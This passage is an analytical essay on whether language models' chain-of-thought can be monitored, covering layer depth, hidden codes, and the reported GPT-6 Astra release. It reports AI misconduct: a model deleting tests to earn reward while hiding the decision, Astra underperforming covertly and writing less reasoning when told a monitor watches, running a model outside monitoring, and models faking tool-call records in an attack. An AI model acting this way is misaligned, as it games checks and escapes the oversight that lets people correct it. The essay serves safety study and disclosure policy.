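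The best answer is that a model doesn't need a guarantee of success. It could use experience to come up with a few hundred promising plans, one of which might be good enough. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, one of Leela Chess Zero's networks earned a strong rating of 2,418 when it judged positions without searching. Leela was much stronger, at 2,858, when it simulated 400 continuations per move.

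Parallel search seems a weaker objection than stored policies, because it depends on training to supply good candidate plans. It is most plausible when a mediocre plan would be good enough. If a plan has to work against people who notice it and respond, it will probably need revising.

### Plans spread over many passes

An 80-layer model that writes 2,000 tokens runs 160,000 layers in sequence, so a plan spread over all its forward passes could be very long. Whether the plan can stay hidden depends on what information each pass can get from earlier ones.

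Later passes can use hidden vectors from earlier ones, but only at a higher layer. If an 80-layer model forms a plan in layer 60, later passes have only 20 layers in which to develop it. The model can retain a finished plan for a long time, but it can't keep developing one without putting something into its tokens.

Those tokens could still look ordinary if the model used a private code. *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses* argues that imitation alone won't teach a model to hide a plan this way, because the information people unconsciously put into their writing wouldn't advance a plan to defeat humanity. Reinforcement learning might teach it to do so if a code helped it earn rewards.

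Paraphrasing the text as it appears, the test mentioned earlier, could expose such a code, but Redwood Research points out several limits:

- The paraphrasing has to be frequent. Otherwise the model can finish its coded reasoning before the next paraphrase and state the result in plain words.
- It may miss a code that the model uses only on rare, important occasions. It has a better chance against sabotage that takes careful thought many times over, such as spoiling a large number of research papers.
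- It preserves meaning, so it would miss a model that consistently used "good" to mean "bad". Redwood thinks a model is unlikely to stumble on an elaborate system of this kind.

Even if this objection is right, the plan still has to pass through tokens. The objection is only that people may not be able to understand those tokens, and whether they can depends on how the model is trained.

### When ordinary work contains the reasoning

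Visible reasoning can also serve a harmful purpose without containing a secret code. A model asked to find security flaws in a program writes them all down as part of the job. Deciding to leave one out of its final report might take a single extra step. Nothing in the long, visible chain of reasoning is suspicious.

A long harmful plan can require few hidden steps, because the model only has to hide those between the last readable result and the harmful choice. Suppose a plan has 40 dependent steps and the assigned work covers 37 of them. Only the other three have to stay hidden, and tested models can manage that many without writing them down.

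*Vestigial reasoning in RL* discusses an OpenAI experiment with a similar pattern. A model could earn rewards on programming tasks by deleting the tests that its code had to pass. When training penalized it for writing about such tricks, it began to write long attempts at a real solution and then delete the tests anyway, with almost no mention of that decision beforehand. The post suggests that the long attempts no longer served any purpose for the model.

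The best reply is that a monitor can read the actions as well as the reasoning. If the reasoning lists a flaw that the report omits, anyone who compares the two can see the difference. Deleted tests are visible in the code. Most jobs also overlap little with the projects on Redwood's list, since few involve working out how to run unsupervised copies of a model. But Redwood expects models to write more of the code that trains future models, and that work could overlap heavily with the projects on the list.

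This objection seems the most damaging, because it holds even if all four premises are true. The plan is long, the model has to write most of it down, and people can read every word, but they still can't tell from the text what the model is about to do.

### A task with thirty dependent decisions

How much we can infer about a task from the depth limit depends on what information the model has at the start. For example, a task might involve 30 decisions, each of which determines the options for the next.

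In one version, the prompt contains a complete map of 91 points, made up of a starting point and 30 stages with three possible situations each, and lists all the permitted moves between them. The model has to name a first move from which it can still reach the goal. If every move is permitted, there are 3³⁰ possible sequences, or about 206 trillion. But the model doesn't have to check them one at a time, because they all draw on the same 91 points.

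Five rounds of doubling cover routes of up to 32 moves. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, this takes 5 × 2 + 18 = 28 layers, and the map and workspace take about 762,000 tokens. A model with 80 layers and a context of a million tokens has enough of both, except that the construction also needs some attention to later positions. So the number of layers gives no reason to think the model has to write anything.

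Existing language models would probably have to write out their steps, since the ones tested failed at much shorter distances. A developer who tests a model on maps like this can conclude that, for now, it needs text to solve them. More training could change that, even with the same architecture. A right answer without a chain of thought doesn't show that the model didn't plan.

In the other version, an agent has to get old laboratory software running on a new computer. It makes about 30 changes, and each one depends on the result of the one before. Even if every change could have only two results, a plan covering every case would need 2³⁰ − 1 decisions, more than a billion. The agent can't choose all its changes before it starts, but that is mainly because it doesn't yet know the results.

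The feedback divides the task into 30 parts, each starting with new text and ending with a visible action. The model gets at least one full pass for each decision. If each change requires planning ten steps ahead, and each step takes eight layers, one pass through 80 layers is just enough, and the model could finish the task without writing any explanation. If each change required planning 50 steps ahead, the model would need at least five passes per decision, with at least four tokens between them and probably many more.

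The chess network shows that a model can adapt its moves to an opponent's replies over a 30-move game without writing any reasoning. But it learned from ten million games. An agent might also handle a familiar installation problem without written reasoning, but it would be more likely to need written reasoning for an error it had never seen.

People who watch the agent can see each change it makes and the result, and they can step in after any change. As long as training has kept the text readable, they can also expect most long reasoning about new problems to appear in it, but they can't expect it to explain every choice. If the 17th change is harmful, the agent may have decided on it in a few hidden steps, using only the results that everyone could see. But if that change came from a strategy the agent had been developing since the start, with each stage taking most of a pass and building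 on the conclusions of earlier stages, those conclusions must have gone through its tokens.

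## Judging a model whose architecture is secret

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 without describing its architecture. The training section of the accompanying safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), doesn't give the number of layers or mention whether any run more than once. Outsiders who want to know how much Astra can work out between two tokens have to rely on a news report, a short reply from the company and test results.

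### What is reported, stated and inferred

Earlier that week, the technology publication The Information had reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which would make it a looped transformer. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an online post from the following day, the report compared OpenAI's approach to the one Geiping and colleagues used for Huginn.

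Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as writing that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines if the report was true. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out what happened in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Others worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

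Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse, but for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. Gizmodo notes that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper that called this monitoring valuable but fragile, so he has a stake in the technique.

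The table shows where the main claims about Astra's architecture come from.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra reuses some of its layers | The Information's report |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep the chain of thought legible | The Information's report and, in Kahn's paraphrase, OpenAI's researchers |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement, which gives no figures or method |
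| Astra uses three or four loops | A guess in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* |
| Astra may be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models | An inference by Redwood Research |

In the quoted remarks, Pachocki neither confirms nor denies that Astra has loops. Some coverage also exaggerated the effect of looping. A looped model can write a chain of thought like any other model, contrary to Kahn's claim that its only readable output is the final answer. OpenAI's tests show that Astra does write one. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, makes the same correction, saying that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, just as ordinary layers do, and doesn't by itself suppress the text.

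### What a factor of two would change

If Pachocki's statement is true, and "depth" means the longest chain of operations in one forward pass, Astra still counts as shallow under the theorems, because doubling a constant depth gives another constant. A forward pass with twice as many layers can still solve only problems in TC0, under the same assumptions about precision as before.

For a model of fixed size, the effect of adding layers depends on the task. GPT-4's layer count is secret, so suppose it had 80 layers and Astra has 160. If a task's steps can't be merged and each takes at least one layer, the most steps one pass can do rises from 80 to 160. If each step takes eight layers, the limit rises from 10 to 20. For a chain of 1,000 steps at one layer each, the minimum number of passes falls from 13 to 7, and the minimum number of intermediate tokens linking those passes falls from 12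 to 6.

For tasks whose steps can be combined in pairs, going from 80 layers to 160 adds little in practice. The construction for tracking five objects can combine about 275 billion rearrangements with 160 layers, a million times as many as with 80, but a context of a million tokens can't hold a list anywhere near that long.

Redwood projects that ordinary scaling would also have roughly doubled depth in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra. However, Redwood thinks OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If the previous model was two thirds as deep as GPT-4 and Astra is twice as deep as GPT-4, Astra is three times as deep as its predecessor. Redwood therefore considers a twofold or threefold jump from the previous model possible even if Pachocki is right.

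The statement is also compatible with reused layers. In the example above, Astra could reach 160 layers by running 160 different layers once each, or by running 20 layers once and a block of 35 four times. The two designs would have about the same opaque serial depth, and there is no obvious reason why the looped one would be harder to monitor. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that the looped design would be slightly easier to monitor, because sharing weights restricts what the model can compute.

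Loops matter more for how deep a model could be made later. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that Pachocki's statement would still be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI has set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could deploy Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, and whether it would perform better that way. A developer who wants a deeper standard transformer has to train one, using more compute for the extra layers throughout training, but might be able to deepen a looped model just by changing a setting. Huginn was trained on up to 32 loops, according to the post, and could use 64 when tested.

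So far there is little evidence that looping a model's layers many more times would help much. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs the same 22 layers twice. Its developers found that two passes gave the best trade-off, since more passes barely improved the model and made training much slower. This agrees with most of the research on looped models described earlier. But these are small models that learned mainly by predicting text, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how looping works at Astra's scale, or after long reinforcement learning on hard problems.

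Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He asked experts on circuit complexity about this kind of argument, and so far they have agreed that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. He calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". The objection applies to GPT-4 as much as to Astra. A pass through 80 layers already leaves room for a few hidden steps, and a harmful choice may not need more than that. Comparing Astra with GPT-4 can show how much has changed, but it can't establish that GPT-4 was safe.

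### How much harder Astra is to monitor

On the day it released Astra, OpenAI reported a clear fall in monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own tests, and OpenAI's system card includes the results. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time a person needs for maths problems that the model solves half the time without writing (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
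| Followed a constraint on its chain of thought (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor caught from the chain of thought, when the model tried to hide them (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| Could solve a long maths problem in secret while doing other work (OpenAI) | No | No |

The first row bears most directly on hidden planning. Astra's time is 8.6 times Sol's, or about three doublings. At the pace Greenblatt estimated in 2025, one doubling every nine months, an increase that large would take more than two years. UK AISI warns that it had limited time for testing and that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate Astra's score.

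The second row covers what a model can keep out of its text, or put into it, when asked. Astra's control weakens considerably as its reasoning gets longer, as it did in earlier models. UK AISI also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol. Its reasoning is generally understandable, but phrases with no clear meaning are more common.

For the third row, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the chain of thought still caught almost all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but few of Astra's. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also sees the model's actions, caught almost none of either model's deliberate mistakes under any instructions. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably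 catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

Astra sometimes wrote less reasoning without anyone telling it to hide. In another test, OpenAI instructed it to attack a decoy storage system. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. When OpenAI told Astra in the prompt that such a monitor was watching, the monitor caught substantially fewer. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and some of the successful attacks contained none at all. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

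Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to misbehave, and they don't show how often it would do so on its own. They also don't show that reading the model's actions solves the problem. A full-context monitor reads the actions as well as the reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes another passage of the system card, which reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than Sol's at most output lengths.

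### Why the fall need not come from depth

A model can do more in one pass without extra layers. Filler tokens helped DeepSeek V3 do so, and better training can too. Raschka points out that a larger model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, could also write fewer intermediate steps than a smaller one, such as GPT-5.6 Luna.

The maths test measures difficulty by how long the problems take humans, so a rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes doesn't mean that Astra can take 8.6 times as many dependent steps.

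Control over the chain of thought has even less to do with depth. Choosing a wrong answer on purpose takes a step or two, which Sol could also fit into a single pass. Sol gave just as many wrong answers, but it wrote down what it was doing. The models differ in what they write down when they don't have to. Korbak and colleagues expected this tendency to be less reliable than the necessity of writing reasoning down.

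OpenAI's own explanation fits this. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the fall to greater control over written reasoning on simpler tasks and to an ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. But that ability could be a result of extra depth, so the explanation doesn't rule depth out.

Redwood Research calls the cause unclear but says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. A rough calculation supports this. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments on open models in which the time horizon without written reasoning doubled when the number of layers rose by a factor of 1.3. If the same relation held for Astra, having 2.3 times as many layers as Sol would explain the whole rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes. That ratio is within the range Redwood thinks possible.

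But according to the post, those experiments had several confounding factors, and reused layers will probably help less than new ones. The calculation shows that depth could be the cause, but so could better training or leaked test problems. If Astra does have loops, OpenAI could test whether depth matters by repeating the maths test with different numbers of them. A sharp drop in the score with fewer loops would be good evidence that it does, provided OpenAI had also trained the model to work at those settings.

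### What Astra apparently still has to write

One of OpenAI's experiments tests the depth argument almost directly. Astra had to do a programming job while secretly solving an unrelated maths problem and hiding the answer, a number, in its code. OpenAI chose problems that take Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, so that they would be too long to solve without written reasoning. Astra could solve them alongside its work, but a monitor that read its reasoning and actions always noticed. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide long reasoning inside text about something else, and that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that don't need a chain of thought.

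This is good evidence that Astra still needs to write out its reasoning, whatever its architecture. It is also the easiest case for a monitor, because the maths had nothing to do with the programming and OpenAI had told the monitor to look for irrelevant maths. A harmful task that shares most of its reasoning with the assigned one would stand out much less.

OpenAI found such a case when it asked Astra to sabotage a copy of the company's internal systems during ordinary programming work. Given step-by-step instructions, Astra ran a model outside the monitoring system. It presented the change as a permitted test, alongside real benchmark work, and the monitor that read the full transcript didn't flag it. Astra's overall rate of evading that monitor was close to zero. But it didn't need a long hidden plan in this case, because it could follow the plan in the instructions and use the visible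 work as cover.

The Hugging Face attack suggests another way to get by with little hidden reasoning. The models faked tool calls, the records of what they had asked other software to do. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a model that can work out how to fake these records in one pass doesn't have to plan a whole escape in that pass, because it can do the rest of its thinking where no monitor looks. It suggests that twice GPT-4's depth is probably not enough to devise a robust way of doing this, but that ten or twenty times might be. These figures are guesses, but the argument shows why defeating a monitor may take far fewer steps than the plan itself.

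### What developers could disclose

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked companies to publish independently verified figures for opaque serial depth. The figures would cover every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Each company would report the greatest depth among its models in real use, and typical depths for those its staff use widely.

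Pachocki's statement gives depth as a multiple of GPT-4's, whereas Redwood wants a comparison with an open model, whose depth anyone can calculate. GPT-4's architecture is as secret as Astra's, so even if the statement is true, readers can't use it to work out Astra's depth. The statement also omits how OpenAI counted, whether the figure is for the number of loops in use or the highest number available, and whether it covers models that OpenAI hasn't released.

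An auditor with confidential access to the architecture could calculate the depth of Astra and of an open model by the same method and publish only the ratio. Redwood Research suggests that even this access may be unnecessary, and that it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false claims to the auditor. This would protect trade secrets better, but it would depend on employees knowing the architecture and being willing to speak.

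Outsiders who can only use the model have less to go on. They can test what it does without writing out its reasoning, but they can't tell whether a high score comes from depth, training or memorized answers. Getting access to the written reasoning can also be difficult. In tests on long simulated cyberattacks, UK AISI found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from the interface it used.

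Redwood also proposes that companies measure how much a new architecture or training method improves a model's ability without a chain of thought, and compare that with how much it improves the model overall. If ability without a chain of thought rose much faster than past models would suggest, the new architecture or method would probably be moving reasoning out of the text. This comparison would catch a problem whatever its cause, whereas a depth figure would miss one that came from training. But the result depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's ability to reason without writing, so Redwood asks for substantial fine-tuning first.

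For similar reasons, the proposal asks for stress tests, in which researchers train a model to carry out a harmful side task without revealing it. Outside experts would review the unredacted results, perhaps every six months. Companies would also say what evidence would persuade them that a deeper architecture is safe to monitor, and roughly how much of their research goes into such architectures.

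Depth figures would be least informative about groups of agents. Agents that share parts of their stored internal vectors could exchange a lot of unreadable information while adding little to the longest chain of steps. Redwood wants companies to disclose separately whether their agents communicate or store memories in this unreadable form.

Some of this advice predates Astra. The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI helped found, had recommended that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, all else being equal, until other methods of inspecting models provide similar insight. The recommendation doesn't define how much extra depth is too much. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to help create an industry-wide standard with precise technical terms, and Pachocki promised to share more about Astra's architecture later. Redwood Research argues for settling such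 questions while new designs are still prototypes, because a company can abandon an architecture more easily then than after building its leading model on it.
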